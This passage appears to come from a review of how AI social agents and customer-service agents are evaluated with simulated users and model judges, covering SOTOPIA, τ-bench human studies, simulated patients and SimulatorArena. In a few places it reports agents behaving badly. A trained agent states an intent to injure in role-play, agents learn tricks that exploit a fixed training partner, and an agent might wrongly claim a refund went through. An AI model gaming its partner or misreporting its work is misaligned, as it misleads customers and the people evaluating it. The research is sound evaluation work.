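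An average can also hide a serious failure in one scenario. Training the Mistral agent to imitate GPT-4's conversations raised its average goal score from 5.07 to 7.27 and its average score for social rules from −0.15 to −0.04, where 0 is the best possible score. Wang, Yu and colleagues also examined nine episodes for each agent by hand, using a SOTOPIA task in which one character wants to injure someone and the other wants to prevent it. When the trained agent played the attacker, it expressed an intention to go through with the attack in every episode counted, and it used about twice as many toxic words as the untrained model.

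The final SOTOPIA-π agent, which had also trained on its own best episodes, expressed that intention in 44% of episodes, the same rate as GPT-4. It averaged −0.07 on social rules, slightly worse than the agent that always went ahead. A developer using that average to choose between the two would have picked the wrong agent for this scenario.

### Why easy tasks raise every agent's score

Zhou and colleagues describe most of SOTOPIA's scenarios as fundamentally cooperative. In one of these, Samuel wants Mia to join a weekend trip, and his instructions mention that they could share expenses and that he can offer her something to persuade her. If the model playing Mia is inclined to agree, almost any polite offer will work, so Samuel's score is a poor measure of how persuasive he is.

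A simple model shows the effect on comparisons. Suppose that a share c of episodes succeed whatever the agent does, because the goals are compatible or the partner gives in. In the rest, the agent succeeds with probability s, which depends on its skill. Then:

success rate = c + (1 − c) × s

| Share of episodes that succeed anyway | Agent with s = 0.5 | Agent with s = 0.7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
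| 80% | 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| 20% | 60% | 76% | 16 points |

The easy tasks raise both agents' scores and shrink the difference between them. If people give in less readily than models do, replacing the simulated partner with a person lowers c, so both agents succeed less often and the difference between them grows. In that case, a simulation full of easy tasks would make the agents look more successful, and closer in performance, than they would be with people.

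*SocialRL* provides some evidence of how much an agent's success can depend on its partner. It uses 259 scenarios that were not selected for difficulty and scores each conversation yes or no. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 57% of conversations when its partner was a small Qwen2.5 model, and in 79% when its partner was another copy of GPT-5.5. With the same change of partner, a small Llama model that Wang and colleagues had trained rose from 50% to 70%. The change therefore raised success rates by at least 20 percentage points for two agents of very different ability. As a partner, GPT-5.5 may give in more easily, or it may be better at finding an outcome that satisfies both sides.

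Bargaining leaves less room for this because two agreeable speakers can't both get the price they want, though a partner that gives in still makes the agent look good.

### How far the hard tasks support the conclusion

Human raters scored only hard episodes, because rating the full set would have cost too much. Nobody measured whether the SOTOPIA-π agent is also worse than GPT-4 on easy tasks, where the judge may have missed the difference.

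On the hard tasks, the judge overrated the trained agent by 1.42 points and GPT-4 by 0.64. If the same errors applied to the other 380 tasks, people would rate the trained agent at about 6.6 and GPT-4 at about 7.3. If the judge instead overrated both agents equally on those tasks, people's ratings would also be nearly tied.

The human ratings that do exist for untrained models don't settle the matter. The table shows how far the judge's average goal score exceeded the human one, first in the original SOTOPIA study and then on the hard episodes of the SOTOPIA-π study:

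| Model | Excess across all kinds of task | Excess on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.26 | 0.13 |

On the hard tasks, the excess was larger for GPT-4 and much smaller for GPT-3.5. The two studies used different raters and partners, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, nothing in them suggests that a judge's error on hard tasks also applies to easy ones. In customer-service tests, the mismatch between simulated and real users also varies with difficulty.

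The choice of tasks creates a separate problem, because some of the low GPT-4 scores used to choose them will have been bad luck. Suppose that GPT-4's true average varies from task to task with an SD of one point, and that random error in the measured averages has the same SD. Half of the variance in the measured averages is then luck. Because of *regression to the mean*, a task on which GPT-4 scored three points below its usual level would, on average, be only 1.5 points below it in new episodes. The rule also favours tasks on which some other model did well, and some of that model's success will have been good luck.

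Both effects put GPT-4 at a disadvantage in the episodes used for the selection. The SOTOPIA-π paper does not make clear whether GPT-4's scores on the hard scenarios come from those episodes or from new ones. But GPT-4 still outscored the trained agent, so a bias against GPT-4 can't explain the gap, and a fairer choice of tasks might widen it.

However, GPT-4's disadvantage is probably modest. GPT-4 scored 1.70 points lower on the hard scenarios than on the full set, while GPT-3.5 scored 2.06 points lower, so the hard scenarios do not seem unusually bad for GPT-4. The trained agent also learned by imitating GPT-4 and may have picked up some of the same weaknesses. A bigger reason for doubt is that the human gap is based on only 28 episodes per agent.

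### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports goal scores for a wide range of models and training methods. GPT-4o was both the partner and the judge for every score in this table:

| Agent | Full set | Hard subset | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with the paper's own training | 8.78 | 7.65 | 1.13 |
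| Qwen2.5-7B with AMPO | 8.60 | 7.50 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Sotopia-RL | 8.31 | 7.17 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7.82 | 6.81 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.14 | 6.69 | 1.45 |
| OpenAI o1 | 8.09 | 6.65 | 1.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.42 | 6.64 | 1.78 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 7.96 | 6.33 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.92 | 6.20 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 6.71 | 5.90 | 0.81 |

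(AMPO is a 2025 method that trains an agent to choose how much to reason before each reply.)

In the 2026 method, the agent starts each turn by thinking about the situation and writing a short strategy with an aim for that turn, such as rebuilding trust with a friend who feels neglected. It then writes its reply from a second prompt, which includes the strategy but not the thinking.

The agent first learns to imitate GPT-4o, then trains by reinforcement learning with rewards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each situation, the agent writes eight possible replies, and Claude gives each one a goal score. If the variance of those scores is above 0.3, the reward depends on how far the reply advanced the goal. Otherwise, the differences may only be noise, so the reward depends on how well the reply follows the strategy. In either case, replies that repeat the agent's previous turn get a lower reward.

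The researchers had measured this noise by making eight almost identical copies of each of 50 dialogues, changing only a space, some punctuation or a single word. The scores still differed between copies, with variances of up to 0.6, or a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points.

The gap between training methods was larger on the hard subset. An agent trained with the same two steps as the complete method, but only on the goal score, reached 8.56 on the full set and 7.23 on the hard subset. The complete method scored 0.22 points higher on the full set and 0.42 points higher on the hard subset.

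It is less clear that the hard subset separates strong untrained models. The seven large models in the table span 0.60 points on the full set and 0.77 on the hard subset, only slightly more. Their order changes a lot between the two, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropping from first to fifth and Gemini rising from last to second.

Some of this reshuffling may be chance. If goal scores vary between episodes with an SD of two points, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 0.5 points with 140 hard episodes per model, and about 0.2 points with 900 episodes from the full set. Claude trails GPT-4o by 0.33 on the hard tasks, which is well within the margin, and leads by 0.23 on the full set, which is just outside it. The hard tasks spread the models out a little more, but there are so few of them that the full set may rank these models more reliably.

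Scores on the subset also depend heavily on the partner and the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, Yu and colleagues' Sotopia-RL agent scored 6.38 when its partner was DeepSeek-V3 and 7.75 when its partner was a small model trained to imitate GPT-4o. With that small model kept as the partner, the agent's score ranged from 7.35 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge to 8.25 with GPT-4. Even with GPT-4o as both partner and judge, Yu and colleagues report 7.17 in one table and 7.39 in another. That difference of 0.22 is larger than the 2026 method's 0.15 lead over AMPO.

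The human evidence for the 2026 method is narrow. At 50 points in hard conversations, three linguistics graduate students chose the best strategy and the best reply from three versions of the agent. They preferred the version that had learned both steps together over the two that had learned them one after the other. The students did not rate whether whole conversations achieved their goals, so it is unclear how people would score the agent that GPT-4o rated at 7.65.

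The table also can't show whether these tasks are still hard for the strongest models of late 2026, because all the untrained models in it date from 2024 or early 2025. The scores for GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 are identical to those Yu and colleagues published in 2025, so the newer paper probably reused them.

A stricter judge can make even ordinary scenarios difficult. In the *SocialRL* test, GPT-5.5 achieved its goal in 69% of conversations on average across four partners, compared with 60% for the best small model trained with *SocialRL*'s method and 49% for a small model trained with Sotopia-RL. In the table above, a small model with that kind of training beats GPT-4o. The difference may be entirely because GPT-5.5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, but *SocialRL*'s judge is also stricter.

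### Forty episodes with the same person

Tasks can also become harder when the speakers share a history. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) put each pair of characters through 40 consecutive episodes and gave them a memory of the earlier ones. GPT-4 wrote new scenarios modelled on SOTOPIA's, and the researchers checked them by hand. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and people played the characters, and GPT-4 was the judge.

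Some episodes affect later ones. In one series, a character has to persuade the other to donate to a charity, and a later episode repeats the request for a different cause. Someone who has already given may be less willing to give again, so an approach that worked in the first episode may fail in the tenth.

When the characters received the full text of all their earlier conversations, every model's goal and believability scores fell over the 40 episodes. The linked tasks get harder by design, which may explain part of this decline, but people's scores stayed high throughout, which suggests that the tasks remained manageable.

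Goel and Zhu then replaced the full text of each episode with a 200- to 300-word summary of what happened, which negotiating techniques worked and what each character had learned about the other. Scores improved significantly, so much of the earlier decline probably came from the models' difficulty finding what mattered in a very long text. In a set of harder, handwritten scenarios that required the characters to use what had happened before, the models stayed believable, but their goal scores dropped well below people's even with the summaries. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long histories better.

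The judge, GPT-4, also had trouble with the long histories and increasingly overrated believability late in the series. Goel and Zhu therefore added a checklist of eight faults, such as stating a private goal word for word or confusing the current episode with an earlier one, and subtracted five points for each. A character that starts with 9 out of 10 falls to 4 after one fault and to 0 after two, so these scores are not comparable with SOTOPIA's usual believability ratings. The checklist is not fully reliable either. In a manual check, 66% to 98% of GPT-4's positive verdicts were correct, depending on the item.

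Goal scores had no such correction. If GPT-4's goal ratings also became too high as the histories grew, the models declined more steeply than the scores show.

An average over the whole series would hide the decline. An agent whose goal score falls steadily from 8 to 4 has the same average as one that scores 6 every time, although the second agent is doing much better by the fortieth conversation.

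## How simulated users behave differently from real ones

A SOTOPIA score depends on both a simulated partner and a model judge, and their errors are hard to tell apart. Customer service tasks don't need a model judge, because software can check whether an order or booking ended up correct. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of check, with a language model playing the customer. Researchers can replace that model with a person and keep the tasks, agent and scoring the same, which isolates the partner term introduced in the first section.

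### How τ-bench works

τ-bench has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. The simulated customer receives an instruction that the agent can't see.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Her instruction therefore says she prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know how much each would save. It also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

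When the conversation ends, software checks two things. The database must match the one correct outcome, in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The agent's messages must also contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is the product of the two checks:

reward = (1 if the database is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent gave the required information, otherwise 0)

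This works only if every task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguity. Of the 40 failed conversations they examined, 4 had still failed because of a typo or ambiguity in the instructions, which they then fixed.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. In one conversation, it accepted the lamp the agent recommended without checking its features. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents have to cope with this. But this justifies the simulated customer's mistakes only if real people make the same kinds of mistakes about as often.

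### Replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study. They recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

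Replacing simulated users with people also changed what the customer could see. Participants saw some of the agent's reasoning and database searches on their screen, while τ-bench normally hides the agent's tool use from the customer. This may have affected the results, since showing people an agent's reasoning changed how conversations turned out in the hiring and laptop scenarios described earlier.

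GPT-5 also screened the human conversations, and the researchers kept only those that passed. An author checked 51 of its decisions and considered 6 of the 15 rejected conversations acceptable. GPT-5 assessed, among other things, whether participants had followed the instruction with reasonable effort, so the screening may have removed some careless or confused customers, whom a real company would still have to serve. If so, the remaining participants resembled simulated customers more than the full group did.

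### Four differences in behaviour

Zhou and colleagues grouped the customers' behaviour into four measures: communication style, information pattern, clarification and reaction to errors. The table gives some of the individual counts behind them:

| Measure | What the researchers counted | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
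| Communication style | Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Turns that propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Simulated users differ from real ones in *communication style*. For example, when the agent handling an air purifier return asked for a name and ZIP code, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating a user, gave the same facts in a full sentence and added that, unfortunately, it didn't remember the order number.

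The same task illustrates the *information pattern*, which describes how much a customer reveals and how early. GPT-4o later confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message, and the conversation ended after three turns, while the participant needed eight. The agent at first failed to find the account, and the participant was not sure which order the purifier belonged to when the agent asked.

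*Clarification* covers questions, doubt and certainty. In another task, where the customer wants to exchange a luggage set for the same one in red, a participant asked whether that was even possible. GPT-4o generated the same question but added remarks about possibly being cursed with bad luck and crossing its fingers. Some simulators were too hesitant, but UserLM-8B, a fine-tuned simulator, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of turns. It used words such as "definitely" in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people.

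In the researchers' example of *reaction to errors*, the agent opened the wrong flight booking and the participant twice replied "Wrong reservation". On the same task, the simulated user, GPT-4o, apologised, asked for help and moved on to another request.

The evidence is weakest for this last measure. The researchers found these behaviours by matching words and phrases, such as "instead", in all of a customer's turns, without checking whether the agent had just made an error. Someone who asks for a blue kettle instead of a red one would count as changing approach even if the agent had done everything right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they chose the example conversations to illustrate the patterns.

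### The User-Sim Index

To combine the counts, the researchers used the *Dice coefficient*. If M is the simulator's figure for some behaviour and H is the human figure, then:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

The result is 100 if the figures are equal and 0 if only one of them is zero. GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, for politeness and about 7 for very short turns. A simulator that does something twice or half as often as people scores 67.

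The formula depends only on ratios, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones. On a sample of 50 tasks, people asked the agent to clarify something in 0.8% of turns and one simulator never did. That small difference gives a Dice score of 0. The formula also compares averages, so if half the customers are rude and half are effusive, a simulator that is always mildly polite could still match them.

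Each behavioural measure is the average of its Dice scores. The *User-Sim Index* is the average of the four behavioural measures and two other components:

- **Agreement on success rates.** The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. At each level they took the difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, ignoring its sign. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks, and subtracted the result from 100%.
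- **Agreement on ratings.** After each conversation, the participant filled in a survey about the agent. The researchers converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 1, measured how far the simulator's answers were from the person's on average, and again subtracted the result from 100%.

People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The table sets both beside a simulator with a much lower score:

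| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 26.4 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 71.2 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 50.8 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 48.9 | 93.5 |
| Agreement on success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Agreement on ratings | 74.3 | 72.7 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **60.3** | **92.7** |

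Communication style accounts for about 7 of the 16.7 index points between DeepSeek and people, while agreement on success rates accounts for less than 1. The index is therefore a poor guide for a developer who only wants to predict how often an agent will succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the second-lowest index of the 27 general-purpose models, even though it matched the success rates as closely as one group of people matched another.

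More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Scores tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's models. These results give little reason to assume that models released since then do better, though they may.

A simulator can also score well on such measures and still be a bad substitute for a user. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal, in simulated users working with agents on websites, games and other projects. Measures adapted from the 451-person study detected none of these faults. Those measures came from customer service, so this was a hard test for them. But even in τ-bench, counting polite phrases and order numbers would be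 a poor way to catch a user who sounds natural but asks for the wrong thing.

### Agents looked more successful with simulated customers

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulated customer. It also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. With the four fine-tuned simulators, it succeeded less often than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned simulators' difficulty in following the instructions.

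The researchers describe the simulators as an "easy mode". A customer who supplies every detail early and stays cooperative after an error leaves the agent less to work out. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show which behaviours raised the success rate. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose style was among the least human, are a reason to doubt that style matters much.

Some of the difference may come from the role-play, because participants had to remember someone else's wishes and sometimes follow complicated instructions. In one task, the customer has $1,131 of credit on a card, has placed an order for more than $1,160, and must ask about four possible solutions in a fixed order. A participant who skips one may leave the database in the wrong state, and the agent then scores 0. Since real customers can change their minds without failing a test, the success rate with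 people in this study could be lower than the rate with real customers, which would exaggerate the simulators' advantage.

Faults in τ-bench could have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues note that later audits found problems with some of its tasks and rewards, and reply that people and simulators faced the same tasks. That answers the concern only if the faults affect both equally. If a task has two reasonable solutions and the software accepts only one, a simulator that follows its instruction exactly may find the accepted one more often than a person does.

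The researchers also acknowledge that nearly nine in ten participants spoke English as their main language, that all of them talked to the same agent, and that each task had only three human conversations. With so few conversations per task, the study supports claims about averages much better than claims about any one task. When the researchers tested five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, their order on the index barely changed, but no people talked to that agent.

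### When the customer and the automatic reward disagree

A simulated user sometimes also rates the agent afterwards. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, in this role, rated the agent more generously than the participants did on almost everything except whether it had completed the task. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. Its ratings of whether the agent seemed human-like, a question with three possible answers, were higher by 55% of the scale. Participants who had dealt with the agent often found it robotic.

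The automatic reward often did not match participants' judgments of whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that received a 1. The association between the reward and participants' judgments was 0.168, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

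Part of this disagreement is harmless. Some tasks test whether the agent correctly refuses a request that breaks the rules, and participants could say that the agent had failed because of a policy it had clearly explained. In 81% of the cases where they said this, the reward was 1, meaning the agent had done its job even though the customer didn't get what they wanted.

The 70.6% is harder to interpret. The software may have wrongly rejected a solution that was good for the customer. Or it may have correctly failed an agent that refunded the wrong card and then said everything was in order, which a customer who can't see the database would believe. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many conversations fall into each group.

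There is good evidence that people miss such failures. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people read 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of the conversations that the readers rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. The readers' satisfaction therefore did not predict whether the agent had succeeded. These readers were not the customers, and the result also depends on how τ²-bench defines success. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the participants' 70.6% as the true success rate of conversations that the software marked as failures.

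### Other simulators and other groups of people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues also had real people play the user in τ-bench, but recruited them in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used GPT-4o as the agent throughout and included only the retail tasks.

They began by changing the simulator and found that the agent's success rate on all 115 tasks depended on which model played the customer:

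| Model playing the customer | GPT-4o's success rate as the agent |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The range is almost 9 percentage points. A company that tested its agent first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and then with Claude Sonnet 4.5 could report a large improvement without having changed the agent.

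For the human part of the study, the researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. To measure difficulty, they had GPT-4o play both sides of each candidate task five times. They picked three tasks on which the agent never succeeded, three on which it succeeded once, and so on up to five times. About 340 people then did four tasks each.

Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60% (three out of five attempts). These errors mostly cancelled out in the averages over all 18 tasks, which were 50% in simulation and 45.2% with the American participants.

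The result for the hardest tasks is partly what we would expect from regression to the mean, because the researchers used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to measure simulated success. An agent with a true success rate of 30.8% on a task will still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, and the researchers chose from 115 tasks. New simulated runs would probably have produced some successes too.

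The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to attribute to luck. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent averaged 67.8% over all the shop tasks, so new runs of the tasks where it scored 60% should, if anything, have scored slightly higher. This is better evidence that people were harder to serve, although it comes from only three tasks.

The participants also differed among themselves. The researchers compared White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary:

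| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The difference between the dialect groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, but only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. One dialect group was entirely White and the other entirely Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups.

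Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent's success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. These differences were not significant. The simulation's average error was 18.9 points for Indian participants, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English.

The benchmark gives one success rate, so it can't be accurate for two groups that the agent serves unequally well. A developer who saw only the simulated success rate of 50% would have nearly the right average for speakers of Standard American English, but no sign that the agent was failing other customers more often.

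Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent was at fault in 48.9% and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. A team working from the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes, but based on the failures with people, it would do better to help the agent notice when a customer has misunderstood or left something out. Role-play probably raises the 62.2% figure, since misreading the instructions counts as the customer's mistake.

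### Simulated patients

The user's behaviour matters even more when the user, not the agent, makes the final decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and decide what to do, on a scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

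The researchers also had the three models answer the questions directly, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model's help did no better than the fourth group at choosing an action, and they did worse at naming conditions.

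The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 94.9% when given the full scenario. Many participants then left that condition out of their answer. The models had suggested 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

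Simulated patients were better at this, and they chose actions about as well as the models did alone. The prompt stated that GPT-4o had no medical knowledge, but the model could still use all its information about which symptoms matter, much as the models could still process Spanish when playing a character who couldn't understand it.

The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing an action, people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, simulated patients' scores on a scenario had no relationship to people's scores.

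The weak relationship for actions counts against the simulated patients less than it seems to. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Human success rates were less extreme, so even if the simulation had ranked the scenarios perfectly, human success would have risen by less than 10 points for every 10-point rise in simulated success. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only ten scenarios. The result for naming conditions is still poor after allowing for both points.

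*The Average Patient* (2026) finds a similar lack of variation when comparing simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a symptom questionnaire. Across 17 models, the simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On most questionnaires, they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas two real people can reach the same total with quite different symptoms. A clinical agent that talks only to simulated patients like these gets little practice at telling such people apart.

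The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were not ill, and the models were from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may generate better questions. Bean and colleagues argue that such improvements would not necessarily help people use the models, and could even widen the gap between the knowledge in a model and what its users learn from it.

### Where simulated users agree with people

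Simulated users may still be useful for choosing between agents. The two human studies of τ-bench each used a single agent, so they measure how much an agent's score differs between simulated and real users, but can't test whether agents rank in the same order with both.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of simulators. It collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. In each conversation, a participant worked with one assistant to solve a maths problem or to write something such as an email or a blog post. Participants chose their own problem or topic, so they had more of a stake in the conversation than someone playing a customer. Afterwards they rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

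GPT-4o then took the person's place, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants. Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings for each assistant at each level of difficulty or for each kind of document, which gave 27 averages per task, and checked whether simulated and human ratings put them in the same order. The table shows how closely each order correlated with the human one:

| Who talked to the assistant | Who rated it | Maths tutoring | Writing |
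|---|---|---|---|
| Person | GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o with a profile of the person | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o without a profile | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The profile described how the person wrote and behaved and, for the writing task, what they wanted from the document. With this profile, replacing the person with a simulated user reduced accuracy only slightly in maths but considerably more in writing. The simulated conversations cost about 10 cents each, compared with $5 to $6.50 for human ones.

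These simulated users still didn't write like people. In maths, their messages averaged 23.5 words, compared with 15.5 for people, and they often failed to reproduce habits such as avoiding formal mathematical notation. Even so, the ranking of the assistants was fairly accurate.

The correlation of 0.70 in the writing task reflects only a modest ability to separate the better assistants. People gave all the assistants similar ratings except for two weak ones from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. Those two account for 6 of the 27 averages, so a simulator that rated them lower and ordered everything else at random would still reach a correlation of about 0.52.

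The profiles are also a problem, because GPT-4o wrote each one from the same conversation that the simulator then had to repeat. If a poor tutor left someone confused and impatient, the profile may describe a confused and impatient person, and the simulated conversation will go badly partly for that reason. The simulated shopper in the first section had the same flaw. Dou and colleagues later compared 18 assistants using the same set of profiles for all of them. This removes the unfairness between assistants, but the correlations in the table don't show how accurate such a comparison is.

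*On Evaluating User Simulators* offers some independent support. It compared six simulators, and the one from SimulatorArena came closest to reproducing a reference ranking of agents, but another matched real users' behaviour more closely. So the most human-like simulator is not necessarily the best one for ranking agents.

How well a ranking holds up also depends on how different the agents are. Bodhwani and colleagues tested 25 agents, made from 14 models of very different ability. A judge's ranking of the agents correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by automatic reward when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customers, and at 0.93 when GPT-5.4 did. Changing the simulator barely affected this agreement, whereas in *Lost in Simulation* it changed a single agent's success rate by up to 9 points. But no people talked to these 25 agents, so the study didn't test whether the order would be the same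 with real customers.

The ranking was much less reliable for agents with similar success rates. When two agents' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the one with the lower rate 31% of the time (plausible range 12% to 50%), compared with 0.9% for pairs that were further apart. More than half of the pairs in the top half of the ranking differed by less than 10 points, and developers are most likely to be choosing between these top agents.

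## Does training against a simulated partner help with other partners and with people?

A developer comparing finished agents needs the simulated user only to reproduce the differences between them. Training requires more of the simulated user, because the agent learns whatever raises its score with that user, whether or not it would work with anyone else.

### How an agent comes to depend on its partner

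A simulated partner that never changes can reward tricks, such as repeating an offer until the seller gives in, and can also leave useful skills unpractised. If a simulated friend agrees to a weekend trip after hearing any reason, the agent gets no extra reward for finding out which reason matters to that friend, so it never learns to ask.

In an early study, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues built bots that chatted with a partner about how to divide some books, hats and balls, which each side valued differently. A bot first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practised by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of the imitating bot. It learned to hold out for better deals, which worked well against the frozen copy. But people more often walked away with nothing rather than give in.

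Lewis and colleagues froze the partner because the bots' messages drifted away from ordinary English when both sides kept learning. Two copies that learn together can settle on any convention that suits them both. Suppose two copies of a model practice selling each other chairs until they learn to treat the first price named as final. The first speaker names a price near the middle, the other agrees at once, and every sale goes through. A person who opens at $65, expecting to haggle, would get the chair for $65, which is $25 below the seller's target. The agent would not have learned to resist a low opening bid, because no partner in training made one.

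Carroll and colleagues (2019) showed the same effect with people in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players prepare and deliver soup together. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with each other but much worse with human players. Agents trained with a model built from recorded human play did better with people. Suh and colleagues cite this result as the basis for their study of chat assistants.

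Partners also differ in how hard they make a task for every agent, so a trained agent's score with a new partner means little by itself. A fairer measure is the gain from training with each partner:

gain with a partner = trained agent's score with that partner − untrained agent's score with that partner

The gain has transferred fully if it is as large with new partners as with the training partner. If the agent improves only with the training partner, it has learned something specific to that partner.

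### Sotopia-RL gains most with the model that supplied its data

Sotopia-RL's line-by-line rewards come from conversations in which GPT-4o plays both characters. After each conversation, GPT-4o also rates each line's contribution from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues multiply this rating by the speaker's final goal score, so a line rated 0.5 gets 4.5 if the speaker's goal score is 9. They do the same for relationship and knowledge, put the three results on a common scale and average them.

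The reward model learns to predict these values from only the conversation up to each line. The agent, already trained to imitate GPT-4o's lines, then trains on one reply at a time. It generates several possible replies to the same situation, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The reward for a practice reply doesn't depend on how any partner answers it. The agent learns about partners through the reward model, which has learned which lines tended to lead to success when GPT-4o was the partner. This information seems to matter a great deal. When GPT-4o rated the lines without seeing how the conversation continued, reinforcement learning did not help. The agent scored 6.69 on SOTOPIA-hard, compared with 6.76 before this training. With ratings based on the whole conversation, it scored 7.81.

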